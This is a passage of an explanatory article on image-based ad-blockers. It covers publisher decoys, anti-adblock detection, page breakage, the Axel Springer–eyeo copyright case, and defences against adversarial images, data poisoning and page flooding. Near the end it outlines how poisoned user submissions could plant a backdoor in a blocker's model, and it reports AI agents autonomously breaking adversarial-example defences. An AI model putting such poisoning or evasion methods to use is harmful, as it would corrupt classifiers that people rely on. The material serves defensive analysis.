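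When the researchers tried the attack on Facebook, it failed because of a redirect that nobody had designed as a defence for the extension. Facebook sends clicked links through a system called Link Shim, which inspects the address before redirecting the user. Ad-Highlighter couldn't follow that redirect, so its simulated click never reached the attacker's page. Facebook could also have sent its real "Sponsored" links through Link Shim, which would have prevented Ad-Highlighter from confirming that they marked ads.

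Clicking only on images that a model has identified as the AdChoices logo wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker could post a picture that the model mistakes for the logo and attach a link to it. This attack would fail if the model never made mistakes, but then the blocker would have no need to click.

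## What wrongful removal does to publishers and users

Some publishers want an ad-blocker to remove harmless content from their own pages. They can use the removal to identify visitors who block ads, and a visitor whose page stops working may switch the blocker off. Other publishers lose readers or sales because of wrongful removals they did nothing to provoke.

### How a decoy works

A publisher can test for an ad-blocker with a decoy, also called a honeypot or bait. For *Ad-Blocking and Counter Blocking* (2016), researchers read 22 detection scripts by hand and found that they relied on the same simple idea:

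1. The publisher adds a harmless element to the page, such as an empty box, and names it "ads" because filter lists often target such names.
2. If the visitor has an ad-blocker, it hides or deletes the box.
3. A script on the page checks whether the box is still there.
4. If the box has gone, the script shows a warning, covers the article or offers a subscription.

The box advertises nothing, so hiding it is a mistake by any definition of an ad, but the mistake harms nobody until the script responds to the hiding.

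Many publishers get these scripts from a supplier. In the 2016 study, 48% of the 315 websites with detection code used scripts from just five domains. Storey and colleagues describe two other tests. A script can check whether a well-known piece of advertising code has loaded, or measure small delays that a blocker causes.

A suspicious name wouldn't fool a blocker that analyzes only images. Its model would have to classify the decoy's image as an ad, as happened with the nearly blank patches that Tramèr and colleagues computed.

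Estimates of how many websites use anti-ad-blocking code depend heavily on how researchers count. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found such code on about 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites. *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (2019), which appears to be the newest count of this kind, found it on 666 of the top 5,000, or 13.3%. The two studies used different methods, so the lower figure doesn't mean the practice had declined.

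The 2019 researchers counted a website if it triggered a rule in Nano Defender, a filter list that targets scripts for detecting ad-blockers. With an older set of rules, they found only three such websites among the same 5,000. An earlier study that used a version of the Nano list had found these scripts on 8.7% of the top 5,000 websites. The 2019 researchers think the share rose both because more websites detect ad-blockers and because the rules for finding the scripts improved.

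*Ad-blocking* (2017) checked about 30,000 individual pages for requests for known scripts that detect ad-blockers. The share of pages making such a request was 10.8% with no ad-blocker installed and rose to 33% with AdBlock or Adblock Plus switched on, presumably because some pages load more detection code after a first check.

*From Blocking to Breaking* (2024) reports that only a fraction of the websites that detect ad blockers ask visitors to switch them off. The researchers visited 1,500 websites with and without blocking extensions, searched for phrases typical of such requests, and checked the results by hand. They included inner pages, which they expected publishers to guard more closely than front pages.

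### Facebook's hidden labels in ordinary posts

When Adblock Plus updated its rules in August 2016 to catch Facebook's disguised ads, Facebook complained that the update also hid posts from friends and Facebook pages. A spokesman told Fortune that this wasn't "a good experience for people" and called ad-blockers "a blunt instrument".

By 2018, Facebook's code was making ad-blockers more likely to remove ordinary posts by mistake. According to the BBC, the company had put a hidden "Sponsored" label in every regular post, so filter authors had to work out which labels users could see.

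Tramèr and colleagues describe the hidden labels as honeypots that Facebook added to break the site for people with ad-blockers. That interpretation is reasonable, but Facebook may only have wanted to make the label useless for finding ads. Either aim would produce the same code, and the BBC's report includes no explanation from the company.

This case also qualifies the assumption by Tramèr and colleagues that publishers avoid disrupting their visitors' browsing. A broken feed helps Facebook if users blame the ad-blocker and switch it off, but not if they leave. Facebook can take that risk more easily than most publishers because users can't get their friends' posts from a rival website, whereas a newspaper's readers can often find the same news elsewhere.

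Facebook's extra code also affected people who had never installed an ad-blocker. It caused trouble for screen readers and made the website less efficient, according to the BBC. In 2021, The Markup found that further changes, this time to code in features for visually impaired users, were stopping outside groups from automatically collecting news feed posts to monitor the platform.

A visual ad-blocker would ignore these labels, because hidden text doesn't appear in a screenshot. To break the feed for the ad-blocker's users, Facebook would have to add something to ordinary posts that misled the model, such as a faint adversarial pattern.

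### Hiding the blocker from the page's scripts

A decoy works only if the page's script can detect that it has disappeared. Storey and colleagues therefore proposed a blocker that returns false results to the script. They borrowed the idea from rootkits, malicious programs that avoid discovery by changing what a computer's operating system reports about itself.

Their prototype leaves each ad in place and covers it with a blank box:

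1. It puts all the blank boxes in a new branch of the DOM, separate from the branch that holds the publisher's page.
2. It replaces the functions that scripts use to explore the DOM with versions that never reach the new branch. The researchers found 40 such functions in Firefox.
3. It rewrites the page's styling rules so that they apply only to the publisher's branch, and adds rules that position the boxes over the ads.
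4. It watches for ads that move or change size and adjusts the boxes to match.

Suppose the blocker has covered a decoy with a blank box, and a script checks the decoy's size. The decoy itself hasn't changed, so the script gets the original size. If the script then searches the page for anything on top of the decoy, the altered functions leave the box out of the results.

This works for a visual ad-blocker or for hiding rules, but not for network rules, which stop an ad from loading. The ad company's server then never receives the request, and a false answer inside the browser can't change that.

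The prototype also left a trace that scripts could detect. Scripts read some facts about an element, such as which element contains it, from stored values called properties. The extension has to replace those properties with functions, and a script can detect the replacement with a standard JavaScript command, `Object.getOwnPropertyDescriptor`. Storey and colleagues point out that the script would learn only that some extension had altered the page, and extensions do this for many reasons. But a publisher might refuse everyone whose browser shows such signs, which would turn away some people who don't block ads.

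A blocker built into the browser can avoid leaving this trace because its developers can change the browser's own responses, leaving no replacement for a script to find. Percival, the image classifier that Din and colleagues built into Chromium, may be even harder to detect because it clears an image's pixels and can leave the page's elements unchanged. A script that examined the DOM would find the image in its usual place. If the browser removed the blank space, however, the surrounding elements would move, and the script could measure that.

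Storey and colleagues also considered having the browser keep two copies of the page, removing ads from the one on the screen and answering every script from the untouched one. This would work with any ad-blocker, but it would take an enormous amount of engineering, and a server might detect the technique if both copies requested the same files.

The last option is to find the detection script and disable it. An earlier tool did this by replacing known scripts with harmless versions. Forbes defeated it by serving all its site's code in a single file, so the tool couldn't replace the detector separately. Storey and colleagues instead searched the code for telltale patterns and edited it before it ran, which disabled every detector they knew of. They argue that the contest can't escalate further because an extension can overwrite a page's scripts but those scripts can't overwrite the extension,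 so publishers can only disguise their detectors better.

That argument assumes a browser that does what its user wants. Storey and colleagues acknowledge that companies funded by advertising may not want to provide one. Their script-editing tool ran as an ordinary extension in Firefox, but in Chrome it needed a separate program to intercept the web traffic.

Hiding the blocker from a page's scripts also harms honest publishers. If a shop's customers can't see the "buy" button, the shop might use a script to check whether an ad-blocker has removed it. If the blocker returns false results, the script would wrongly detect that the button was still there.

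### Pages that stop working

Researchers use "breakage" for damage that blocking tools do to parts of a website that are neither ads nor tracking. The large studies of breakage cover filter lists and other ways of blocking code, so they are only indirect evidence about visual ad-blockers.

In *Defining "Broken"* (2023), Nisenoff, Borem and colleagues analysed 18,932 reviews and problem reports for ten popular extensions, including Adblock Plus and uBlock Origin. They kept only reviews with three stars or fewer, since unhappy users were the most likely to mention breakage. Five researchers sorted the complaints into 38 types, and two people checked each set.

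About 5,700 of the discussions mentioned breakage. Common complaints included these:

| Problem | Share of discussions about breakage |
|---|---|
| Page fails to load | 14.4% |
| Video missing or faulty | 10.0% |
| Page loads slowly | 9.6% |
| Website detects the extension | 7.2% |
| Images missing or faulty | 6.9% |
| Unspecified content missing | 5.7% |
| Faulty formatting or style | 4.4% |
| Website refuses access | 4.2% |
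| Conflict with another extension | 4.2% |
| Login fails | 3.6% |
| Links don't work | 3.2% |
| Buttons don't work | 2.4% |

Forms and text fields together accounted for less than 1.5% of complaints. These shares don't show how often a typical page breaks. People are also more likely to report a page that won't load than a picture they never knew was there.

The consequences vary with the website. One user couldn't download tax forms from a financial company. In Firefox's strict privacy mode, the interactive figures disappeared from the US state of Georgia's daily COVID-19 report, and a reader might have assumed that the state hadn't published any.

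Some damage appears only when the visitor tries to do something. *Blocked or Broken?* (2022) gives the example of a form deep inside a website that looks normal but doesn't submit correctly. Someone checking only the front page would miss the problem.

*SINBAD* collected reports of breakage from the EasyList, uBlock Origin and AdGuard forums, keeping only those that had led a maintainer to change a filter list. The researchers tried to reproduce a sample by hand. Between 25% and 44% of the problems, depending on the forum, appeared only after the visitor clicked, scrolled or typed.

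SINBAD is a detector that could help maintainers find such problems before releasing a new rule. It visits a page three times: with no filter list, with the list that caused the reported problem, and with the corrected list. On each visit, it clicks or types in the parts of the page most likely to matter to a visitor. A separate model chooses those parts, narrowing about 40 elements per website to two or three.

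The researchers trained the detector by comparing the visits. Anything that disappeared only with the faulty list was probably legitimate content, while anything that disappeared with both lists was probably an ad. They report that SINBAD is 20% more accurate than the best earlier detector, partly because it can find problems that appear only after a click.

A visual ad-blocker would cause a different mix of problems. It doesn't stop files from loading, so it shouldn't disable a login service by blocking its script, though it could remove the login button. The closest match in the SINBAD data is breakage from rules that change the page itself, mostly by hiding elements. Such rules alone caused 32% of the problems from EasyList, 60% from uBlock Origin and 58% from AdGuard. Hiding the wrong element is therefore a large part of breakage even without an image classifier.

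Users may also be slower to complain about a visual blocker's mistakes. Nisenoff and colleagues surveyed 95 people, 46 who used blocking extensions and 49 who used browsers with built-in blocking. Participants ranked missing images among the least important types of breakage, and news websites among the sites where breakage mattered least. But they were judging the inconvenience to themselves, and a missing photograph may matter much more to the person who posted it.

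### What users do next

Nearly everyone in the survey had experienced several types of breakage, but few had reported it through a blocking tool's own system. In an earlier study that Nisenoff and colleagues cite, users said extensions rarely broke websites. Both can be true, since a person may remember many kinds of problem over several years without encountering one often.

People who described trying to fix a page usually said they had weakened or removed the blocker. Of about 2,660 discussions that mentioned an attempted fix, 45% mentioned disabling the extension entirely, 33% uninstalling it, and 27% changing what it blocked. Only 7% mentioned disabling it just for the affected page, which would have kept the protection elsewhere.

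By the paper's own counts, limiting the blocker in some way was a response in 90% of the discussions that mentioned a fix, and in no more than about 42% of those that mentioned breakage. The paper misreports the second figure as over 90%. The sample also overstates how readily people give up on a blocker, because someone who writes a one-star review has often just uninstalled the product. Some users said they were disabling the blocker only until the developers fixed the problem.

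Even so, these reactions show why a publisher might break its own pages on purpose. One AdBlock user wrote that they would "rather sit through the ads" than put up with constant buffering. If that user switches the blocker off, every website they visit can show them ads again, including the one that caused the buffering.

Publishers who have been blocked by accident rarely hear about it. Users mentioned contacting the broken website in only six discussions and abandoning it in eight. Filter-list maintainers can take a long time to fix the problems that are reported to them. In the SINBAD data, fixes took an average of 5 days for AdGuard, 14 for EasyList and 36 for uBlock Origin. The EasyList times had a standard deviation of 194 days, so a few very old reports probably raise these averages a great deal, and most users presumably waited less.

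### Publishers who did nothing to cause it

Digiday's *'Just four dudes'* reports that dozens of visitors to Autotrader UK, a website where dealers advertise cars for sale, complained that they couldn't see the dealers' listings. Staff found that everyone who complained was using an ad blocker, and traced the fault to EasyList.

People had come to the website for the listings. One of EasyList's authors wanted Autotrader to change its own code, but that would have meant altering hundreds of thousands of pages. Autotrader asked for an exception to the rule instead, and the problem took nearly a week to resolve.

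In the six months before the article, changes to EasyList also broke the "buy" buttons on the shopping site The Inventory, the video player on Animal Planet's site, the navigation on Fandom and the styling on the job site Indeed. Many such faults occur because a developer used a word like "advert" in the page's code. Maintainers often fix them within hours, but some publishers find it easier to rename the element themselves.

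Digiday gives no figures for lost sales or readers. A rough calculation shows how a loss could build up. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visitors a day, 22% of them use an ad-blocker, half of those use the faulty list, and 2% of visitors would normally buy something. If the "buy" button disappears for them, the shop loses

10,000 × 0.22 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 22 orders a day

or 154 in a week. Only the 22%, from the 2015 study, is a measured figure, and some customers might return later or try another browser.

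Marty Kratky-Katz, whose company Blockthrough helps publishers show ads to Adblock Plus users, told Digiday that such mistakes were "a price worth paying" for those who favour ad-blocking. But the mistakes also harm people who had no say in the decision to block ads, such as a car dealer whose listing disappears.

A visual ad-blocker's mistakes would probably be more scattered than a filter list's. One bad rule in EasyList breaks the same button for everyone who uses the list, so complaints arrive in a burst and the maintainers have a specific line to correct. An image model might remove one dealer's photograph and leave the next, and there would be no rule for anyone to change. The publisher would also see nothing unusual in its server records.

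### Axel Springer against eyeo

The German publisher Axel Springer has spent years trying to stop eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus. *Werbeblocker IV* (2025), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), notes that a faulty list entry in 2016 hid editorial content on one of the publisher's websites. Springer asked for one order against suppressing its ads and another against suppressing its articles in this way.

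Springer first challenged ad-blockers under competition law. Meyer (2016), in *Major Ad-Blocker Suffers Defeat Over Business Model*, reported that German courts had repeatedly found ad-blockers legal before Springer won a partial victory over eyeo's business model in June 2016. According to heise online's *Copyright*, Springer's attempt to have the software banned under competition law finally failed in 2018, and its lawyers turned to copyright.

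Publishers could still challenge ad-blockers under antitrust law. In October 2019, the Federal Court of Justice sent a case about an ad-blocker provider back to a lower court. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, if the provider dominated its market, the court would have to weigh all the interests involved and might declare the ad-blocker unlawful.

In the copyright case, Springer argued that the code of its websites is a computer program, which nobody may copy or alter without permission. It made three separate claims:

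- Loading the page's HTML file into the user's memory copies the program.
- Adblock Plus alters the program when it changes the DOM and the other structures that the browser builds from the file.
- The visible page is a protected multimedia work, and displaying it with the ad-blocker copies it without permission.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected all three claims in August 2023. It held that a publisher who puts a website online for everyone consents to the copying needed to view it, and that Springer hadn't shown that the visible design qualified for protection. It rejected the claim about altering the program on the grounds that Adblock Plus leaves the publisher's files unchanged and only influences what happens when the browser runs them. The court also considered it irrelevant whether the blocker hid only ads or, in a particular case, editorial content as well.

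On 31 July 2025, the Federal Court of Justice overturned the Hamburg court's decision on the claim about altering the program. The other two claims had already failed because the Hamburg court hadn't allowed an appeal on them. The federal judges found the Hamburg court's reasoning unclear and partly contradictory. The Hamburg court had assumed that the HTML file was a protected program without identifying the protected code. It had then found that the ad-blocker affected only the running of the program, but also that the ad-blocker overwrote commands and directly changed code.

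The Hamburg court had also failed to address an argument about bytecode, the intermediate instructions a browser may translate a page's code into before running it. The federal judges said this bytecode, or code produced from it, might be protected and that the ad-blocker might alter it.

The court sent the case back without deciding whether Adblock Plus infringes copyright, so TCI Law's headline, *Ad‑blockers infringing, cheat software not*, overstates the ruling. In the title of *German court decision*, eyeo blames "technicalities" for prolonging the dispute. That understates the ruling, because what counts as the protected program is central to the case.

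The Hamburg court now has to apply a test that the European Court of Justice set in October 2024, after the first Hamburg decision. Under that test, copyright in a program covers its source code, which programmers write, and its object code, which machines run, because these allow someone to reproduce the program. It doesn't cover what the program does. The court must decide whether a web page's code or bytecode meets that test and whether the ad-blocker alters it.

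If so, eyeo could still win. The IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025), an analysis on a copyright law blog, lists three remaining defences: Springer may have consented even to an altered display by making the website freely available, ad-blocking may be necessary for using the website as intended, or an exception for temporary copies may apply. The court would also have to decide whether Springer holds the exclusive rights and whether eyeo is responsible for what happens on its users' computers. No further ruling appears to have come out by early December 2026.

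### Whether covering pixels is different

No court seems to have ruled on a visual ad-blocker. Springer's remaining claim concerns changes to code and to the structures a browser builds from it, so how a blocker removes an ad probably matters more than how it finds one.

A blocker that identifies an ad in a screenshot and deletes the corresponding page element changes the DOM, just as a conventional blocker may. Using a model to choose the element from a picture wouldn't obviously help the blocker's developers in court.

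An extension that covers an ad with a blank box, or with a flashcard as Minus does, leaves the publisher's element in place. But it normally adds its own element to do this, which also changes the DOM and what the browser draws from it. If the court decided that those structures were part of Springer's program, covering an ad might still count as altering the program. The stealthy version by Storey and colleagues would be harder to defend, because it also replaces functions that the publisher's scripts use.

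There is a better argument for Percival, because it acts on the pixels of a decoded image after the browser has built the page, and those pixels aren't instructions to a computer. The court's other ruling that day, on cheat software for a games console, supports this argument. That software changed variable data that a game had stored in memory, which was not infringement according to TCI Law's headline. Springer argues that ad-blockers are different because they change code, but that would be difficult to argue about a photograph that Percival has blanked out.

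A publisher could instead rely on copyright in the photograph itself, which is separate from copyright in the page's code. It would then have to explain how failing to display the photograph amounts to copying or altering it.

One reader of the IPKat's analysis objected that if changing how a page looks infringes copyright, a publisher could also sue the makers of browsers, operating systems and screens, which all let people adjust the display. The objection is strongest for a blocker that changes only pixels, since a monitor's brightness control does the same to every page.

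## Defences and what they cost

Tramèr and colleagues expect attacks on visual ad-blockers to be hard to stop because these products face "the worst threat model for visual classifiers". A threat model describes what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. The attacker has the blocker's model, because it runs on users' computers and anyone can download it.
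2. The attacker prepares the altered image in advance and can take as long as necessary.
3. The attack is entirely digital. Someone who wants to fool a camera with a printed sign must allow for lighting and distance, but an ad network delivers exactly the pixels it has calculated.
4. The attacker can exploit both kinds of error, by hiding ads from the model or by making it flag ordinary content.
5. The blocker must decide almost at once, on a home computer, while the user waits for the page.

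They conclude that defences developed for easier conditions won't protect an ad-blocker.

### How the premises hold up in 2026

Anyone can download Minus and Percival and study their models. AdGuard's experimental extension can instead use a model on a company's servers, which keeps the weights from attackers.

Preparing an attack has become easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences against adversarial examples without human help. Each agent received the paper describing a defence and the code implementing it. The test included 51 defences from research projects and 24 simplified ones written for teaching. In the early version of the study, the best agent broke 21% of the research defences. In the conference version, several agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the teaching ones. Those agents used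 models such as Claude Opus 4, and current models would probably do better.

Updating an ad-blocker's model often could make an attacker's preparation useless. Din and colleagues trained another small network, MobileNetV2, on Percival's existing images. After nine minutes of training on one data-centre graphics card, it was as accurate as Percival, and it correctly classified every altered image that Tramèr and colleagues had made to fool Percival. Din and colleagues argue that a browser could download new models often, so attackers would have to adapt each time.

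But these images were made for the old model. An ad network could download the new one and calculate new changes, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that this requires far fewer resources than training a model. Updates also require more data as models grow. Sending Percival's 1.7 MB model to a million users takes about 1.7 terabytes, while sending them all of Minus's files takes about 430 terabytes.

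The attack is still digital, as it was in 2019, and both errors are still useful to attackers. The time limit is the premise that has weakened most. On a 2019 test computer, classifiers that examine one frame at a time took one to seven seconds per page. Minus now runs a much larger model on a home computer's graphics processor, and the 30 MB model in *PP3D*, a detector of manipulative pages, ran on a phone. Blurring posts until the model has checked them gives a slow model more time, but the user has to wait. Extra time helps because some defences run a model many times on each image.

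The conditions are therefore still bad for the blocker, but that doesn't prove that every defence will fail.

### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, the developers attack their own model while they train it:

1. They take a batch of training images with correct labels.
2. They use a few rounds of projected gradient descent to find small changes that make the current model's answers worse.
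3. They adjust the model's weights so that it classifies the altered images correctly.
4. They repeat this with the next batch, attacking the updated model.

In symbols, they look for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and L the error in the model's answer. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. With three rounds of attack per batch, training takes roughly four times as much computation as usual.

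*SENet* (2024) describes a detector that classifies screenshots of web pages as scams or harmless. With its false-alarm rate set to 1%, changes that a user might not notice cut its detection rate to 61.6%. After adversarial training, it detected more than 97% of scam pages even when the changes were twice as large. For scam campaigns that weren't in its training data, the rate was about 90%.

These results apply to the kind of attack used in training. Training an ad-blocker with a cap of 4 brightness steps would prepare it for slightly altered ads and for the nearly transparent mask, which changes each pixel by less than 3 steps, but not for the patch in the page footer, which needed changes of up to 32.

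False positives are harder to train against than missed ads, because an altered ad still has to look like the one a client paid for, while a decoy can be almost any pattern that readers will ignore. Tramèr and colleagues therefore doubt that training a blocker on decoys publishers have already used would protect it from new ones.

*Auto-ART* (2026) concludes that testing models under several kinds of limit on the perturbation exposes failures that testing under one kind misses. It tests ten models trained to withstand a cap on the change to each pixel, and also attacks them under limits on the perturbation's Euclidean length and on the sum of all its changes.

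### How robust image classifiers are now

RobustBench is a public ranking of models trained to resist adversarial examples. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on three image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the ranked models with ordinary classifiers.

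| Test | Cap, in brightness steps | Most robust model, unaltered images | Same model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, the attack changed the answer for about a fifth of the images that the most robust model had classified correctly. That is a large improvement on 2019, when similar changes to images defeated every ad classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested. But an ad network that could get one ad in five past a blocker might still find the effort worthwhile.

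This resistance comes with more errors on unaltered images. Some of the gap in the table is because the best ordinary models use different designs. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, the robust ones were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so better results may now be possible. An ad-blocker also chooses between two answers instead of 1,000, and nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy robust models lose on that task.

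Even a small increase in false alarms would matter because ads are rare. If adversarial training raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%, someone who viewed 190 ordinary images would lose about six of them instead of two.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, report a smaller trade-off. They adversarially trained CLIP, a model that links images with text, and tested it on detecting sexual and other unsafe images. Small changes to the images made the standard version useless as a detector, while the robust version stayed accurate and did about as well on unaltered images. A similar method might protect the part of Minus that processes images.

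Resisting small changes to an image also doesn't make a model classify it as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed. One might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

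Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. The test guarantees that average, because whenever one classifier in a pair agreed with a person, the other didn't. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was much closer to human judgement than the rest. A more informative test used 17 robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. An advertiser who is free to redesign an ad might therefore find a version that customers recognise and a robust model misses, without having to hide any pixel changes.

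### Why detecting tampering doesn't settle the matter

Developers can add a second model that checks whether someone has altered an image. Such detectors are unreliable, and Carlini and colleagues count more than 30 published defences of various kinds that later research found ineffective. Even a perfect detector would not fully protect the ad-blocker.

A bank that uses face recognition can reject a suspicious photograph and ask for a password instead, but an ad-blocker has to either show an image or hide it. An altered image classified as "not an ad" could be a disguised ad or a harmless picture that someone edited for another reason, and one classified as an ad could be a decoy or a real ad whose disguise failed.

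Any simple rule gives attackers something to exploit:

- If the blocker hides every altered image, a publisher can alter a harmless picture and use it as a decoy.
- If the blocker shows every altered image, an ad network can protect an ad by altering it in a way the detector will notice.
- If the blocker reverses the model's answer for altered images, the same trick works. The model correctly labels the ad, the detector notices the alteration, and the blocker shows the ad.

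Detection could be more useful when only part of a screenshot is suspicious. The blocker could blank out Jerry's altered photograph and classify the page again, which might save Tom's post. This wouldn't work against a mask that covers the whole page.

### Random changes and voting

An attacker calculates pixel changes for a particular input, so a blocker can try to disrupt them by randomly resizing the image or adding noise before classifying it. It can also try to clean the image, for example by compressing it. But an attacker who knows the defence can include it in the calculation and look for changes that work on average over many random versions of the image. Tramèr and colleagues used a similar approach to make one pattern work on many different pages.

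Din and colleagues suggest a stronger version called randomised smoothing. The blocker adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. This comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the same answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

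R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result for an ad-or-not decision. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, then R is about 0.58. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every colour value by one brightness step produces a perturbation of length 1.52, so the guarantee covers a uniform change of only about 0.4 steps. The attack on Percival used changes of up to 2 steps. The blocker might still resist changes larger than the guarantee covers.

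Smoothing also takes time. At Percival's speed, classifying 100 noisy copies of an image would take about 1.1 seconds unless the computer processed them together. The noise in this example is heavy enough to obscure small text, which could make ordinary errors more common.

A blocker could instead run several models and let them vote. This would stop an attack that fools only one of them, such as the altered images that fooled Percival but not MobileNetV2. But an attacker who has all the models can add their losses together and look for one change that lowers the total. Tramèr and colleagues also consider voting ineffective, and point to their altered logos that fooled two methods at once.

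The choice of voting rule is a tradeoff between missed ads and wrongful removals. If the blocker removes an image only when every model labels it an ad, it makes fewer wrongful removals, but an advertiser needs to fool only one model to get an ad through. If one vote is enough for removal, ads are harder to hide, but a decoy that fools any one model can make the blocker remove ordinary content.

### Hiding the model

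If the model stays on a company's servers, an attacker can't calculate its gradients directly. Transfer attacks remain possible, but they usually need larger changes, which are easier to notice.

An attacker can also send images to the blocker and learn from its answers. Reznik and colleagues made their pictures this way, without gradients. Their program tried 22 candidates per round and used the classifiers' scores to choose the next ones. It ran for up to 500 rounds, or 11,000 candidates, per picture. The method needs the model's scores as well as its final answers, so a blocker that displays its confidence, as Minus does, helps the attacker.

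A company could watch for thousands of similar requests and refuse them. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge promising results for this kind of defence, but it offers no protection against a transfer attack prepared entirely on other models.

Protecting a blocker by having a company classify the screenshots would reduce users' privacy, because a screenshot of a Facebook feed may include friends' photographs and private messages to a group. Scrambling the code of a blocker that runs on the user's computer avoids sending screenshots to a company, but an attacker can still install the blocker and study how it classifies images.

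### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere before the model is finished. Adblock Plus collected users' screenshots to train Sentinel, but it couldn't tell an ordinary user from an advertiser. Tramèr and colleagues warn that someone could use such submissions to plant a backdoor, a visual mark that controls the model's answer:

1. The attacker submits many pictures of ads containing the same small mark, arranged so that they enter the training data as ordinary content.
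2. During training, the model learns to treat the mark as a sign that a picture isn't an ad.
3. After the release, the attacker adds the mark to real ads.

Someone could also submit harmless pictures labelled as ads, so that the model later removes similar ones. The researchers describe these attacks without testing them.

Volunteers could propose harmful rules for a filter list too, but a maintainer can read a rule and see what it blocks. Nobody can check a model's weights this way. Testing the model on ordinary images wouldn't reveal a backdoor either, because those images don't contain the mark that triggers it.

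Collecting data without asking users reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Percival labelled images from the web for its own later training. If it mislabelled an altered ad during one of those rounds, the ad would enter the next training set as ordinary content.

People can check the labels, but this takes work. For PP3D, the developers collected about 679,000 screenshots, then removed duplicates and grouped similar pictures. Three people labelled the 318 groups instead of every screenshot. Grouping makes review manageable, but reviewers could miss a small mark in a large group.

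User submissions also raise a privacy problem. Tramèr and colleagues note that a released model might reveal parts of its training data, and Sentinel's data came from people's Facebook feeds.

### Flooding the page

A publisher can overwhelm a blocker by using a script to add thousands of dummy images to a page. Percival takes 11 milliseconds to classify an image, so classifying 1,000 of them one after another would take about 11 seconds. It can classify several at once and in the background, which keeps the page usable, but the real ads may stay visible until it classifies them.

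A blocker can reduce its work by ignoring some elements, as Percival does with small images, but a publisher can then put ads in those elements. A limit on the number of images it checks has the same weakness, because the publisher can place the dummy images first and the ads last. If the blocker blurs everything until it has finished, a flood of dummy images hides the article as well as the ads.

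Blockers that take one screenshot of the whole page avoid most of this problem, since the amount of processing doesn't depend on how many elements the page contains. PP3D checks the page every five seconds. It reduces each screenshot to a short string, much as average hashing does, and reuses its last answer if the string has barely changed. For ad-blocking, though, a whole-page screenshot would bring back the risk that one person's picture causes the blocker to remove another person's post.

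Flooding is risky for the publisher because visitors may blame the website when it becomes slow. Tramèr and colleagues think some publishers would do it anyway, given that Facebook was willing to put hidden ad labels in ordinary posts.

### Limiting the damage

Developers can also design a blocker so that its model's mistakes do less harm.

**Judging one owner's content at a time** prevents one owner's content from getting another's blocked, however easy the model is to fool, but a publisher can still plant decoys on its own page. The blocker will also miss more ads because it can't use the surrounding content as evidence. On Facebook, the advertiser supplies the picture and Facebook supplies the word "Sponsored", so a blocker that separates them completely loses its best clue that the picture is an ad.

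A blocker can cover an item instead of deleting it, as Minus does. This doesn't change how often the model is wrong, but the user can see that something has been hidden. If the blocker deleted the item and closed the gap, the user might never know it had existed.

A reveal button lets users undo a mistaken block. PP3D shows a warning with a screenshot of the suspicious page and lets the user ignore the warning or report it as wrong. With ads, users don't know which covers are mistakes. At Minus's live precision of about 92%, someone with 50 covered items would have to uncover all 50, including 46 ads, to be sure of finding the four mistakes. Showing who posted each item would help, but it would also show the advertiser's name.

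If developers trained on these corrections, advertisers could use the reveal button to report their own ads as mistakes, which would give them another way to poison the data.

**Requiring evidence from a filter list.** A blocker can combine a model with a filter list in two ways. Suppose each finds 90% of ads, the list wrongly flags 0.1% of other content and the model wrongly flags 1%. If their errors are independent, which is unlikely in practice, the results are:

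| Rule | Ads removed | Other content removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove if either flags it | 99% | About 1.1% |
| Remove only if both flag it | 81% | About 0.001% |

Din and colleagues propose having Percival check whatever the filter list misses. This reduces missed ads but adds Percival's wrongful removals to the list's. Removing content only when both flag it reduces wrongful removals but misses more ads, and a publisher can then keep an ad on the page by evading either one.

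Wrongful removal is harder when a combined blocker removes only what both the filter list and the model select, because an attacker has to fool the model about something the list has also selected. Tramèr and colleagues' claim that a combined blocker has the weaknesses of both methods is therefore too broad. The protection depends on how selective the filter rule is. AdGuard's example rule selects every image on the page, so it adds no evidence that any particular image is an ad.

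Percival could run on a developer's computer, visit websites and report ads that EasyList misses. A maintainer would then decide whether to add a rule, so a misleading picture alone wouldn't be enough to remove anything from a reader's screen.

Software can also write the rules. Topciu describes AutoFR, an academic project that proposes rules, tests them on web pages and learns from the results while trying not to break the pages. It produced rules within minutes and was about 86% as effective as EasyList. It doesn't classify images, but a visual model could identify ads for it to target.

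Human review reduces wrongful removals by the model but leaves new ads on screen for longer. Tramèr and colleagues add that advertisers would still have a reason to fool the model, because doing so would delay the new rule. Human reviewers also make mistakes, as Autotrader's missing listings showed. Review helps least on Facebook, where maintainers struggle to write any rule that lasts.

### Does a blocker need to win?

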